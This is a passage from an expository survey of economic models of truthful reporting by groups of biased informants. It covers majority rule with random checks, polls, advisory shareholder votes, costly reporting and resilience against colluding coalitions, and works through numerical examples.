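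| Officers | Gain from lying | Loss from lying | Checking probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 84% |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0.0013 | 50% |
| 21 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 | 12% |
| 31 | 0.00017 | 0.00048 | 1.8% |

If officers are 80 percent accurate, a checking probability of 5 percent is first enough when there are 27 of them. If they are 60 percent accurate, it takes nearly 400. The group can stay small if its members are accurate enough, as in Proposition 1. With three officers, the same 5 percent is enough once their accuracy reaches about 99.6 percent.

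Checking officers leads the commander to make more wrong decisions. Whenever she checks an officer in this example, there is no battle 90 percent of the time, whether the enemy is weak or strong, so she decides correctly only half the time. If she checks in 5 percent of cases, she therefore makes a wrong decision because of checking in 2.5 percent of all cases. A majority vote of 31 honest officers would be wrong in only about 0.01 percent, so nearly all her errors come from the checks. With 11 officers, she would have to check half the time and would be wrong about a quarter of the time, which is worse than relying on one honest officer.

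### What the commander has to know and promise

Gerardi and colleagues' commander does not need to know which way her informants are biased, whereas the council in Battaglini's example does. She asks the officers what they want, and if they are truthful about the enemy, each does best to name their real preference, whatever preferences the others name. To decide how often to check, she needs a lower bound on how accurate their observations are. If she is unsure, she can check more often than necessary, but this leads to more bad decisions. The officers need to know roughly how many colleagues they have and how accurate those colleagues are, but not what those colleagues want.

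The claim that she needs to know nothing about preferences is a little too strong, because both propositions assume that each officer has a single favourite action in each state and prefers it to the others by at least some fixed amount. The accuracy or group size she needs depends on that amount. An officer who desperately wants to avoid battle with a strong enemy, but barely cares what happens with a weak one, may have more to gain by lying than the reward is worth to him.

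The mechanism also requires the commander to keep her commitment. After reading the reports, she usually knows what she ought to do, and if she has picked an officer who wants something else, she has good reason to ignore him. If the officers foresee this, being picked is no longer a reward. Gerardi and colleagues suggest that a court could fix its rule before the jurors hear the evidence, and that a decision maker who faces many groups in turn might keep her word to protect her reputation.

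The proofs assume unrelated errors mainly for convenience. Officers who tend to make the same mistakes split evenly less often and agree with the majority more often, so the commander can check less. The assumption that information is free is harder to defend. An officer whose report hardly ever changes anything has little reason to go out and observe the enemy, and even less reason in a larger group.

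### False majorities and small groups

The check compares an officer's report with his colleagues' reports, not with the enemy's actual strength. If all the others say "strong" regardless of what they see, an officer who truthfully says "weak" cannot change the majority, and he loses his reward if the commander picks him. Under plain majority rule he would be indifferent. The counterweight, which makes honesty strictly better when the other officers are honest, therefore also makes it strictly better to join them when they lie. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that the officers might all prefer such an equilibrium to the truthful one. They note that designers can often extend such mechanisms to remove the false equilibria, but they leave open whether that is possible here.

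A receiver who can investigate the facts does not have this problem. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) studies a decision maker who cannot pay her informants but can verify their claims at a cost. Under the best rule, each informant either casts a simple vote or makes a specific claim, which carries more weight, and she verifies every claim that is decisive. She can catch a liar even if the other informants are dishonest, but only because she has access to the truth.

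In their abstract, Gerardi and colleagues describe their mechanisms as "immune to manipulation by small groups of agents". They are more cautious in the paper's discussion, where they say that groups can manipulate the mechanism but that it is much less vulnerable than many others. If observations are accurate enough, a group smaller than a majority has almost no chance of changing the decision. The smallest group that can profit also gets larger as the number of officers increases.

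With a realistic number of senders, even a small group can gain by misreporting together. In the example with 31 officers and 5 percent checking, three officers who agree to report "strong" whatever they see each gain about 0.00068 from battles they prevent by swinging the majority. Each also loses about 0.00072 from failed checks, including those on the other two, since any failed check can lead to a battle. With four officers, the gain is 0.0016 and the loss 0.0010, so they each gain overall.

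Two officers can be enough to gain by misreporting if they compare observations first. Suppose one has seen a weak enemy and the other a strong one. Their observations cancel out, so they consider the two states equally likely, and "strong" is as likely as "weak" to match the majority. The officer who saw a weak enemy can then report "strong" without raising his risk of failing a check, which may prevent a battle. The pair gains in a group of any size, though the gain is tiny in a large one.

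## Models in which a larger group reports less truthfully

The commander in the last example can get honest reports by adding officers. This works because she chooses between only two actions, she commits to a rule in advance, every officer observes the same enemy, and the officers lose nothing by reporting. Each of the four models below drops one of these conditions, and a larger group is then no longer enough to get honest reports.

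### When every report moves the decision a little

Under majority rule, one report usually doesn't change the outcome, but a policymaker who sets a tax rate can adjust it slightly in response to every answer she receives. In *Information Aggregation in Polls*, Morgan and Stocken (2008) study a policymaker who polls constituents with different ideologies before choosing a policy. They find that everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium in a small poll but not in a large one.

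In a simple version, the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of n respondents observes a 1 with probability θ and a 0 otherwise. The policymaker wants her action to equal θ, while a respondent with bias b wants it to equal θ + b. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that person wants. If all the respondents are honest and l of them report a 1, the policymaker chooses (l + 1)/(n + 2), her best estimate of θ.

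Suppose b is positive and a respondent who has observed a 0 considers reporting a 1. The lie raises the action by 1/(n + 2), whatever the others report. If he is honest, the action is on average b below the one he wants. If he lies, it is off by the difference between 1/(n + 2) and b. He therefore prefers to be honest if the lie would overshoot by at least b, that is, if 1/(n + 2) − b ≥ b, or

b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

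The same limit applies to the size of a downward bias. Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013), in *Strategic information transmission networks*, derive the limit as 1/(2(k + 3)) for k honest senders and a receiver who also has her own observation. That makes k + 1 observations in all, so the two formulas agree. They say their result generalises one of Morgan and Stocken's propositions.

If a respondent with a bias of 0.1 is honest, the action is 0.1 lower than he wants. In a poll of two, lying raises it by 0.25, which makes it 0.15 too high, so he does better to be honest. In a poll of eight, lying raises it by 0.1, exactly as much as he wants. The largest poll in which all respondents are honest has three people when their bias is 0.1 and 48 when it is 0.01.

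A large poll can still be informative if the policymaker's views are moderate. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2008), in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling*, explain that respondents then divide into centrists, who answer truthfully, and extremists, who give the answer that suits their ideology regardless of what they have observed. As the poll grows, the share of centrists shrinks but their number rises, and in the limit the policymaker learns the state.

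For example, suppose biases are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the policymaker knows each respondent's bias and ignores the extremists. For k centrists to answer truthfully, each must have a bias within 1/(2(k + 2)) of zero, and a fraction 1/(k + 2) of respondents do. So k(k + 2) = n, which gives about 9 centrists in a poll of 100 and 99 in a poll of 10,000. A pollster who took all 10,000 answers at face value would learn almost nothing, because with extremists evenly split and a true state of 0.8, only 50.3 percent of respondents would report a 1. Morgan and Stocken warn that statistics that ignore strategic answers are biased and misstate the poll's margin of error, and they construct estimators that correct for this.

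If the policymaker is ideologically isolated, there are too few centrists for a large group to report honestly. For instance, when every respondent's bias is at least 0.05, at most eight can be honest at once, however many she asks.

The overshooting argument applies only when each report matters less as others come in. Galeotti and colleagues contrast it with a model by Hagenbach and Koessler in which the state is the sum of the senders' separate observations, so each report moves the action by the same amount however many senders there are, and their number does not affect honesty. Galeotti and colleagues also find an exception for a sender who must give the same answer to two receivers. If one receiver starts to hear from more people, the sender's answer moves her less. He may then become honest, because he now cares mainly about the answer's effect on the other receiver, whose interests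 are closer to his.

People can also answer polls about their voting intentions less truthfully when the electorate is large. Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a poll?*, show that citizens can report their true preferences in equilibrium if the electorate is small and voting costs them almost nothing. Truthful reporting is not an equilibrium in a large electorate, because respondents gain by misreporting to influence whether others vote.

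### When the receiver decides after seeing the tally

Bernhardt and colleagues report that even if the policymaker restricts herself to two policies, a poll, which does not bind her, may convey no information in situations where a referendum would convey some.

Chen analyses this kind of advisory vote. One of the applications is a company whose shareholders vote on an acquisition while the manager makes the final decision. The shareholders all want the same thing, and each has a noisy observation of how profitable the deal would be. Rejecting it gives everyone 0. Accepting it gives them the following, where t is greater than 1:

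| | High profit | Middling profit | Low profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shareholder | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Manager | t | 1 | −1 |

The manager and shareholders agree about the high and low states. In the middling state, the manager wants the deal and shareholders don't, perhaps because she enjoys running a larger company, so Chen calls it a disagreement state. Earlier papers, including one by Levit and Malenko, left this state out, and the only conflict in them is that the manager accepts more risk. Shareholders want the deal if high profit is more likely than low, while she wants it if the odds of high to low exceed 1/t.

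Suppose each shareholder sees a favourable sign with probability 0.8 if profit will be high and 0.2 if it will be low. A favourable sign multiplies the odds of high profit by 4, and an unfavourable one divides them by 4. The manager accepts the deal if enough shareholders approve. With one approval too few, she must prefer to reject it, so the odds must be below 1/t. But a shareholder who has seen a favourable sign and casts the deciding approval must want the deal, so the odds, including his sign, must be at least 1. The two cases differ by a single vote, and replacing one unfavourable sign with a favourable one multiplies the odds by at most 16, so t must be below 16. If it is, a large group can report almost truthfully and the manager learns whether profit will be high or low. If t is above 16, she learns nothing from the votes.

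Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of middling profit, in which case half of the shareholders see favourable signs. High and low profit are equally likely. If 100 shareholders vote honestly, about 20 approve when profit will be low, 50 when it will be middling and 80 when it will be high. The manager wants the deal when profit will be middling or high, so she accepts it if at least 37 shareholders approve.

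A shareholder's vote then changes the outcome only if exactly 36 of the other 99 approve. If profit were going to be high, about 79 would approve, so a count of 36 is practically impossible. He can conclude that if his vote matters, profit will be low or middling. He wants to reject the deal in either case, so he votes against it even if he has seen a favourable sign. The others reason the same way, so honest voting is not an equilibrium. Without the middling state, the manager's cut-off would be near 50, where high and low profit are about equally plausible and a shareholder's own observation can still decide his vote.

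Chen proves that for any probability of the disagreement state, however small, this happens once the group is large enough. In any equilibrium that conveys information, shareholders who have seen an unfavourable sign reject, and so do nearly all who have seen a favourable one. The expected number of approvals stays below a fixed limit however large the group becomes. A pivotal shareholder can still think that profit may be high only when approvals are this rare.

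Almost everyone now rejects regardless of what they have seen, so a rejection is hardly evidence of low profit. Changing a rejection into a favourable sign therefore multiplies the odds by only about 4 instead of 16. If t is between 4 and 16, the manager of a large company learns almost everything when the disagreement state is impossible, but nothing when it has any positive probability. If t is below 4, some information reaches the manager as long as the disagreement state is unlikely enough.

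Even then, the manager sometimes makes the wrong choice when profit is high or low. In any informative equilibrium, the shareholders would agree with her decision after every possible tally, given what the tally reveals. If she could recognise the middling state, they would disagree with her after some tallies. So she cannot learn everything, and beyond some size, adding shareholders does not make the group better off. These results cover equilibria in which all the shareholders use the same strategy. Chen conjectures that without this restriction, some shareholders could report truthfully while the rest ignored their observations, but the number of truthful ones would still be limited.

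### What commitment changes, and what it does not

Suppose the manager can commit to a qualified majority rule, under which she accepts the deal if the share of approvals exceeds a fixed cut-off. If there are no disagreement states, any cut-off strictly between 0 and 100 percent leads a large group to the right decision. If there are disagreement states, every such cut-off gives the shareholders' preferred result, even one chosen to favour the manager.

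The shareholders achieve this by adjusting how they vote. Suppose she sets the cut-off at 35 percent, which would give her the deal when profit will be middling or high if everyone voted honestly. In a large group, there is an equilibrium in which shareholders with favourable signs approve only about 54 percent of the time. About 11 percent of shareholders then approve when profit will be low, 27 percent when it will be middling and 43 percent when it will be high, so approvals exceed the cut-off only when profit will be high, as the shareholders want. If she instead sets the cut-off at about 66 percent, where the shareholders would set it themselves, they vote honestly, but she still gets the deal only when profit will be high.

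In Chen's solution, she secretly chooses at random between two cut-offs. Suppose the three states are equally likely and there are 100 shareholders. She requires 35 approvals 99 percent of the time and 80 the remaining 1 percent. A shareholder who is pivotal at 35 can infer that he should reject, and one pivotal at 80 can infer that he should approve. Because he does not know which cut-off applies, he must weigh the two possibilities against each other.

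A shareholder facing the cut-off of 80 is pivotal about 10 percent of the time when profit will be high, while one facing the cut-off of 35 is pivotal at most 0.06 percent of the time in any state. A small chance of the higher cut-off is therefore enough to balance the lower one, so his own observation determines how he votes. In this example, honest voting is an equilibrium if the manager uses the higher cut-off with any probability between about 0.5 and 2.7 percent. At 1 percent, she gets the decision she wants at least about 99 percent of the time in every state. As the group grows, the probability she needs falls towards zero.

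Like the commander's checks, this works only if she keeps her promise. If 60 shareholders approve and she has drawn the cut-off of 80, she has to turn down a deal she almost certainly wants.

### When each sender holds a separate piece

In Chen's model and in the commander's example, the senders all observe the same thing, with errors. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies senders whose observations are unrelated. A chief executive might ask the marketing manager about demand for a new product and the production manager about its cost. She cannot use either answer to check the other, so she cannot punish disagreement.

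In their two-sender example, each sender independently observes −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the state is the total of the two numbers. If the receiver accepts the project, she gets the total and each sender gets the total plus 3. If she rejects it, everyone gets 0, so the senders always want her to accept. If one person observed both numbers, he would say whatever led to acceptance, so the receiver would learn nothing and earn 0 on average. With two senders, if she accepted every project with a positive reported total, both would exaggerate.

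Best and colleagues show that she can do better with a rule that is less favourable to good reports than to middling ones. She rejects if the reported total is negative, always accepts if it is 0, and accepts with probability 1/3 if it is 1 or 2. Consider a sender who has observed −1 and is thinking of reporting 0:

| The other sender's number | True total | Chance of acceptance if he is honest | Chance of acceptance if he reports 0 | What acceptance is worth to him |
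|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |

The lie gains him 2 in the second row and loses him 2 in the third. The two rows are equally likely and he does not know which one he is in, so he gains nothing on average. The same calculation applies to a sender who has observed 0 and considers reporting 1. Every other lie makes the sender worse off.

The receiver earns something only when the total is positive, which means 1 with probability 2/9 or 2 with probability 1/9. She accepts a third of the time, so on average she earns (2/9 + 2/9) × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.15. With full information she would earn 4/9. The rule works because the sender doesn't know the other number. Someone who knew both could always report a total of 0.

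She can earn slightly more, 10/63, with a rule that depends on the individual reports and not only on their total. Under this rule, she always accepts when one sender reports −1 and the other reports 1, but accepts with probability only 3/7 when both report 0, although the total is the same. She never accepts when both report 1. She could not keep to either rule if she saw the reports herself, since two reports of 1 would make her want to accept. A mediator who passes on only a recommendation solves this problem, because on average she does best to follow it.

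With many senders, the best rule becomes simple again. Best and colleagues keep the variance of the total constant as the group grows, so that each person holds a smaller piece of the same information. In the limit, the receiver should accept if the reported total lies within a certain interval and reject if it is below or above it. An exaggerated report matters only at the two ends of the interval. At the bottom it gains the sender an acceptance, and at the top it loses him one that would have been worth more. The ends must be placed so that these effects cancel out. If the total has a normal distribution with density φ, and acceptance gives senders the total plus b, the condition for a lower end L and an upper end H is

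φ(L)(L + b) = φ(H)(H + b).

Suppose the total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the receiver gets the total if she accepts, and b is 1. The best interval then runs from about −0.51 to 1.96. She earns about 0.29 on average, compared with 0.24 if she lets the senders decide and 0.40 if she knows the total. She rejects the best 2.5 percent of projects, which everyone would like to accept. This lowers her average payoff only slightly, because such totals are rare when the senders are honest. It also deters lying efficiently, because a lie raises the chance of an extreme total proportionally more than the chance of a moderate one.

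The gap between 0.29 and 0.40 remains however many senders there are, because adding senders only divides a fixed amount of information more finely. Usually, a larger group brings more information, so a small part of it is enough to identify the state and the receiver can do without any one person. Best and colleagues point out that unrelated observations alone do not cause the loss. If each new sender added as much information as the last, the conflict would disappear in a large group.

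### When reporting takes effort

People whose reports rarely matter may also not bother to report. Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart (2018) examine this in *Information aggregation with costly reporting*. Their examples include employees who have interviewed a job applicant and must decide whether to tell the personnel manager their impressions. In the model, everyone wants the same decision, so nobody would misreport. A correct decision is worth 1 to everyone, but reporting reduces a person's own payoff by c.

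The applicant is either good or bad, and each person's observation can be anything from weak to very strong evidence for one of these states. In a large group, only people with extremely strong evidence report it. In one equilibrium, the manager rejects the applicant if she hears nothing. When the applicant is bad, almost certainly nobody speaks, and she correctly rejects the applicant. When the applicant is good, somebody speaks with probability close to 1 − c, and she then hires.

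When the applicant is good, the manager decides correctly with probability at most 1 − c. If she did better than that without a particular person's report, the report would raise the chance of a correct decision by less than it cost. The expected number of people who report therefore approaches a limit as the group grows, which is −(1 − q) ln c if q is the probability that the applicant is bad. With q at one half and c at 0.05, about 1.5 people report on average, whether the group has a thousand members or a million, and the manager misses 5 percent of good applicants in either case.

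Osborne and colleagues prove that if the manager has to treat everyone alike, no rule she commits to, including a quorum, gives the people who report a higher expected payoff than they get in the limit without commitment. Commitment does help if she can single people out. She can name a few employees, ignore everyone else, and promise to make the wrong decision on purpose if any of those named stays silent. Suppose she names 11 people with an accuracy of 0.8 each. If all of them report, she is right 98.8 percent of the time. If one stays silent, she does the opposite of what the other ten reports indicate and is right about 2 percent of the time. Each of them therefore has a strong reason to report if they believe she will keep her promise.

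A less drastic solution is to move money from those who stay silent to those who report. If 10 people in a group of 100 report, each of them receives 0.9c and each of the others pays 0.1c, so the payments balance. Reporting then costs a person only c/100 more than staying silent, which matches his share of the benefit to the group, and the group can achieve its highest possible average payoff.

### When a larger group does help

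Lying carries no penalty in the polling and voting models. If it does carry one, as in Sanesi and Vaccari's model, a larger group can help by reducing the gain from lying. How large the group must be depends on how quickly that gain falls as the group grows.

In the polling example, let d be the amount by which a lie moves the action, 1/(n + 2). A respondent with bias b gains b² − (b − d)², or 2bd − d², by lying. With a bias of 0.1, the gain is negative in a poll of two, peaks at 0.01 in a poll of eight, and then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. If lying itself lowers his payoff by 0.001, he lies in polls of 4 to 192 people and is honest in smaller or larger ones. A policymaker whose poll of 20 produces dishonest answers could therefore get honest ones by making the poll either much smaller or much larger.

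The effect on Chen's example is greater, because an honest group's vote rarely comes close to the manager's cut-off. With 100 shareholders and a 1 percent chance of middling profit, a shareholder who has seen a favourable sign gains only about 0.00003 by voting against the deal. If voting against what he has seen lowers his payoff by even 0.0001, honest voting is an equilibrium again, and the manager almost always makes the decision she wants without any commitment. The collapse of communication therefore depends on the assumption that senders do not mind lying at all.

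The gain from lying falls more slowly with the number of senders, n, when each sender holds a separate piece of the information. If the receiver accepts whenever the reported total is positive, a lie succeeds when the true total is just below zero, and the chance of this shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose each sender observes a plus or a minus of equal size, the total again has a standard deviation of 1, and b is 1. A lying cost of 0.01 then deters lying only with about 6,400 senders or more, compared with 15 in the earlier example of majority rule with an accuracy of 0.8.

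If reporting takes effort, a panel can also be too large for truthful reporting. Suppose, as before, that a shopkeeper gains 1 from a sale, and that making a report reduces his payoff by 0.001, lying reduces it by a further 0.01, and the receiver counts silence as "bad". A shopkeeper who has seen a good sign reports it only if his chance of being pivotal is at least 0.001. One who has seen a bad sign stays silent only if that chance is at most 0.011. With an accuracy of 0.8, both conditions hold for panels with an odd number of members from 15 to 23. In a panel of 13, a shopkeeper gains by calling a bad product good, and in a panel of 25 he no longer gains by recommending a good one. A receiver who knows a thousand shopkeepers should therefore ask only about twenty of them.

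## Proofs about senders who lie together

If two of three shopkeepers agree to call a bad product good, they outvote the third, and a receiver committed to following the majority buys it and loses 2. A proof that considers only unilateral deviations does not rule out this lie, because two shopkeepers have to misreport together.

### Which agreements count

Game theorists have several tests for joint deviations. They differ in who has to gain and in whether the agreement has to hold together.

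An arrangement is k-resilient if no group of up to k senders can deviate so that every member gains. It is strongly k-resilient if no such group can deviate so that even one member gains, whatever happens to the others. The stronger condition matters when somebody can bribe or bully a sender into an agreement that is bad for him. If k is 1, both conditions describe a Nash equilibrium. Majority rule among three shopkeepers is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

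Robert Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium, from 1959, puts no limit on the size of the group that deviates together. Despite the name, it corresponds to ordinary k-resilience with k equal to the number of players, because a joint deviation breaks the equilibrium only if every member of the group gains.

People who agree to lie may break their agreement. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston therefore proposed a milder test, coalition-proofness, in 1987. It ignores a joint deviation if some of the people involved could do better by deviating again while the others kept to the plan. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari 2022) applies this test to managers who can discuss their reports before sending them to the chief executive but cannot commit to what they agree.

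The two shopkeepers' agreement to lie is stable, because if either of them tells the truth instead, there is no sale and both earn 0. Honest reporting under majority rule therefore fails even the milder test. A small cost of lying does not change this, but it makes an agreement among all three less stable, because any one of them could avoid the cost by letting the other two lie. With that cost, the stable agreements are those just large enough to win, such as 51 out of 101 senders.

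A designer can sometimes break up an agreement by making betrayal profitable. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, illustrate this with three pirates who share 300 coins equally unless exactly two of them defect. Those two then take 150 each, so any two pirates gain by defecting together. If pirates can also choose to betray, one who betrays while his partner defects takes all 300 coins. Two pirates who have agreed to defect would then each rather betray, so neither can rely on the agreement.

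Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that in any game with bounded payoffs, a designer can protect any Nash equilibrium by adding such options. With these options, whenever a joint deviation benefits all its members, at least one of them has a reason to break it. But the designer must be able to attach large rewards and punishments to the new options, and in the general result these can depend on what each player privately knows. A receiver who cannot fine shopkeepers and never learns whether the product was good cannot do this.

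### Fewer than half the senders, and half or more

If every sender knows the state and fewer than half of them collude, true reports still form a majority. Arieli and colleagues note that their three-sender construction therefore extends to n senders and colluding groups of any size k below n/2. Majority rule can withstand any two liars among five senders, or any 50 among 101, whatever the senders want.

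Once k reaches half the number of senders, the senders' preferences matter. Arieli and colleagues show this with four senders and groups of up to two. In the product example, suppose senders 1, 2 and 3 want the receiver to buy a good product, and senders 2, 3 and 4 want her not to buy a bad one. Sender 1 could be a shopkeeper and sender 4 a competitor, while senders 2 and 3 want what is best for the receiver. Let g be the probability that she buys a good product and b the probability that she buys a bad one.

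Suppose senders 1 and 2 report "bad" and senders 3 and 4 report "good". The mediator cannot tell which pair lied, so he must choose a single chance of purchase, s, for both cases. If the product is good, senders 1 and 2 lied. Both want her to buy it, so they gain from lying unless s is at most g. If the product is bad, senders 3 and 4 lied. Both want her not to buy it, so they gain from lying unless s is at least b. Together, these conditions require b to be at most g.

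This restriction is harmless, since the receiver wants to buy good products more often than bad ones anyway. Arieli and colleagues prove that the senders impose no other. The mediator can believe any report that at least three of the four senders make and, if they split two against two, recommend buying with a probability halfway between g and b. If the plan is to buy all the good products and none of the bad ones, he tosses a coin after a split. No pair gains by forcing the coin toss, because in either state at least three senders already get what they want.

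Now suppose senders 2 and 3 earn a bonus for clearing defective stock, so they want a sale only when the product is bad. Three senders want the receiver to buy a bad product, and three want her not to buy a good one. The same argument now requires g to be no higher than b, and no receiver would buy under that condition. Only the preferences have changed from the previous case, not the number of senders or the size of the groups.

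Strong resilience is much harder to achieve. In the version where senders 2 and 3 want what is best for the receiver, suppose senders 1 and 2 report "good" while senders 3 and 4 report "bad". If the product is bad, sender 1 has lied with sender 2's help, and sender 1 alone gains unless s is at most b. If it is good, sender 4 has lied with sender 3's help, and sender 4 alone gains unless s is at least g. So g can be no higher than b, and again there is no trade. The shopkeeper and the competitor can each prevent trade if they can get one well-meaning sender to lie too.

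The general theorem has the same form. For any number of states, the senders' preferences produce a list of inequalities, each requiring one of the two actions to be at least as likely in one state as in another. A plan can be k-resilient with truthful reports if and only if it satisfies all of these inequalities and gives the receiver at least what she could get without advice. With m states, there are at most about m² inequalities, so the best plan is easy to compute even when the number of possible coalitions is enormous, as with forty senders, who can form more than 137 billion groups of twenty.

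The theorem does not cover members who compensate one another, and Arieli and colleagues leave that case open. If a sender who gains a lot from a lie can pay one who loses a little, the group's total gain determines whether the lie is worthwhile.

### A stricter rule for three shopkeepers

Majority rule can fail against a pair even when another rule would give the receiver everything she wants, as with three shopkeepers who all want a sale. Under the theorem, pairs of them impose no restriction, because no shopkeeper wants to prevent the sale of a good product. The receiver, or a mediator, can treat any report of "bad" as true and buy only if all three say "good". If two shopkeepers lie about a bad product, the third's report of "bad" still prevents the sale.

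All three together can still defeat this rule and any other, because they are then in the position of a lone shopkeeper.

The rule also depends on all the senders having the same bias. If a competitor who never wants a sale replaces one of the three shopkeepers, the two remaining shopkeepers may report "good" while the competitor reports "bad". As with one shopkeeper and one competitor, the mediator cannot tell which side lied, so good products cannot sell more often than bad ones. When pairs of senders can lie together, the receiver is therefore better off with three shopkeepers than with two shopkeepers and a competitor, and the theorem implies that no other rule can fix this problem for the mixed panel.

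Requiring unanimous approval is also expensive when honest senders make mistakes. With three honest senders and an accuracy of 0.8, a majority approves a good product with probability 0.896, but all three approve it with probability only 0.512. The chance of buying a bad product falls too, from 0.104 to 0.008. The following table shows what the receiver earns on average per product under each rule, with honest senders and with a pair that always says "good":

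| | All three honest | Two always say "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.344 | −0.5 |
| Unanimity | 0.248 | 0.2 |

If the choice is between these two possibilities, unanimity is better for her when the chance of such a pair is above 12 percent.

She earns 0.2 in the last case because only the third, honest report affects her decision. But the pair also gains, because under unanimity its lies raise the chance of a sale from 26 percent, when all three are honest, to 50 percent. So unanimity limits the damage from a pair's lies when senders are fallible, but it removes the pair's reason to lie only if the third sender always recognises a bad product.

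### How many liars a large panel can absorb

Mistakes by honest senders also help a coalition under majority rule. Suppose a share f of a large panel always says "good", and everyone else honestly reports an observation with accuracy p. If the product is bad, a fraction 1 − p of the honest senders mistakenly say "good" as well. The total share of "good" reports is

f + (1 − f)(1 − p),

which exceeds one half when

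f > (p − 1/2)/p.

If senders are perfectly accurate, the liars need to make up half the panel. They need 37.5 percent at an accuracy of 0.8, and 17 percent at 0.6. Their chance of success rises fairly abruptly near these thresholds, even in a panel of moderate size. With 101 senders and an accuracy of 0.8, 30 liars get a bad product accepted about 3.5 percent of the time, and 38 liars succeed about half the time.

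A receiver who knows which answer the liars favor can raise the cut-off for accepting it. If half the panel always says "good" and the rest are right 80 percent of the time, about 90 percent of reports are "good" for a good product and 60 percent for a bad one. A cut-off of 75 percent then separates the two cases.

If the liars might push in either direction, no cut-off withstands more of them than majority rule does, provided the panel is large and honest informants are equally accurate about good and bad products. Let f be the share of liars and p the probability that an honest report is correct. When the liars praise a bad product, the share of "good" reports is f + (1 − f)(1 − p). When they condemn a good one, it is (1 − f)p. These shares are equal when f is (p − 1/2)/p, so no cut-off can then separate the two cases, and this is also the point at which majority rule fails.

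The same limit appears when the senders who are not colluding also act strategically. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) describes landlords and tenants who vote on a housing tax without knowing whether it will raise or lower rents. Whatever the truth is, the two groups want opposite decisions. If the electorate is large and everyone has accuracy p, an approximate strong Nash equilibrium exists only if the larger group's share is above 1/(2p), which means the smaller group's share is below (p − 1/2)/p. At an accuracy of 0.8, the larger group's share must be above 62.5 percent. Above the threshold, every such equilibrium almost certainly leads to the decision that the larger group would make if it knew the truth.

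Below the threshold, each group keeps having a reason to change its votes. If the minority always votes to accept, the majority does better by voting to accept less often. The minority can then win more often by always voting to reject. Deng and colleagues also design a mechanism that tolerates a larger minority in some cases where accuracy differs between the two states, and they prove that, under mild assumptions, no mechanism can do better.

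These results assume that the whole minority can act together. Han and colleagues find that if people can organise only in groups of limited size, majority rule still works even when the minority is almost as large as the majority. A coalition then needs at least (2p − 1)/4 of all voters to overturn the result, which is 15 percent when the accuracy p is 0.8 and 5 percent when it is 0.6.

In the equilibrium behind these figures, half of the minority always votes to accept and the other half always votes to reject, so their votes cancel out. With an accuracy of 0.8 and groups of nearly equal size, the right option gets about 65 percent of all votes when the majority votes honestly. To bring this down to 50 percent, 15 percent of all voters would have to switch to the wrong option. A political party might be able to move that many voters, but a local club could not.

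When senders have observed different things, it can also be unclear what a coalition wants. Arieli and colleagues give an example with five senders who each observe a 0 or a 1 and want the receiver's action to match the number most of them observed. Three have seen a 0 and two have seen a 1. If a sender who saw a 0 shares observations with the other two who saw a 0, he wants action 0. If he shares observations with the two who saw a 1 instead, he thinks 1 is probably the majority and wants action 1. The inequalities still apply to senders with different observations, provided that a sender's preference doesn't depend on whom he colludes with. Shopkeepers who want a sale regardless of quality satisfy this condition.

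### When the whole panel colludes

*Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) studies informed experts who all collude in deciding what to disclose. Under fairly general conditions, the receiver can learn everything if and only if the resulting outcome is Pareto undominated for the experts, meaning that no other outcome would be at least as good for all of them and better for at least one.

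Three shopkeepers do not satisfy this condition, because they would all rather sell every product. Replacing one of them with a competitor changes this, since he loses from any extra sale and the shopkeepers lose from any missed one. The competitor thus protects the receiver against agreements that need his consent, but the two shopkeepers can agree without him, and his presence makes it impossible for her to withstand every pair.

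Vaccari also finds that opposing interests protect against collusion, but in a model where senders face a penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie. The receiver chooses between two actions, and the senders know which is better for her. If she consults them privately, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, but the senders can break this equilibrium by discussing their strategies beforehand. Consulting them in public does not prevent this if they have similar biases.

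The receiver can get truthful reports by consulting two senders with opposite biases in public, one after the other. The first speaker's report determines how extreme a contrary report the second must make to win. The receiver sets this standard so high that the second speaker would lose more by lying than he could gain. He therefore benefits from meeting it only if the facts support him, and the first speaker has no reason to exaggerate. The two also gain nothing by colluding, because in every state one of them already gets the action he wants without lying. Vaccari notes that if lying did not hurt the senders, the receiver could learn nothing in states where both disagree with her.

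*Collusion and Delegated Expertise* compares a single expert who gathers two pieces of information with two experts who gather one piece each. The receiver does better with two experts if nobody colludes, but better with one if the experts can collude both with each other and with the receiver.

### Keeping the senders apart

Ali and Bohren (2019), in *Should straw polls be banned?*, question whether it helps to stop senders from talking before they report. They consider a dean who lets a committee decide whether to hire a candidate. Everyone wants to hire good candidates and reject bad ones, but the committee is more willing than the dean to take a risk.

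Suppose candidates are good or bad with equal probability and the committee has three members, each with an accuracy of 80 percent. The dean wants to hire only if the candidate is at least 90 percent likely to be good, while the committee wants to hire at 40 percent. Three favourable observations make the candidate 98 percent likely to be good, and two out of three make it 80 percent. The dean therefore requires a unanimous vote.

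If the members can talk, they compare observations in a straw poll, and all three vote to hire whenever at least two observations are favourable. Ali and Bohren call this overt collusion. It gives the committee what it wants under any rule that responds to its votes.

If the dean forbids discussion, the members can still collude tacitly by playing whichever equilibrium suits them best. In this example, two members always vote to hire, and the third votes according to what he has seen, so his vote decides the outcome. The committee then makes both kinds of mistake more often than it would after a straw poll. It hires 20 percent of the bad candidates instead of 10.4 percent, and 80 percent of the good ones instead of 89.6 percent. If the dean requires only two of the three votes to hire, all the members vote honestly, and the result is the same as after a straw poll.

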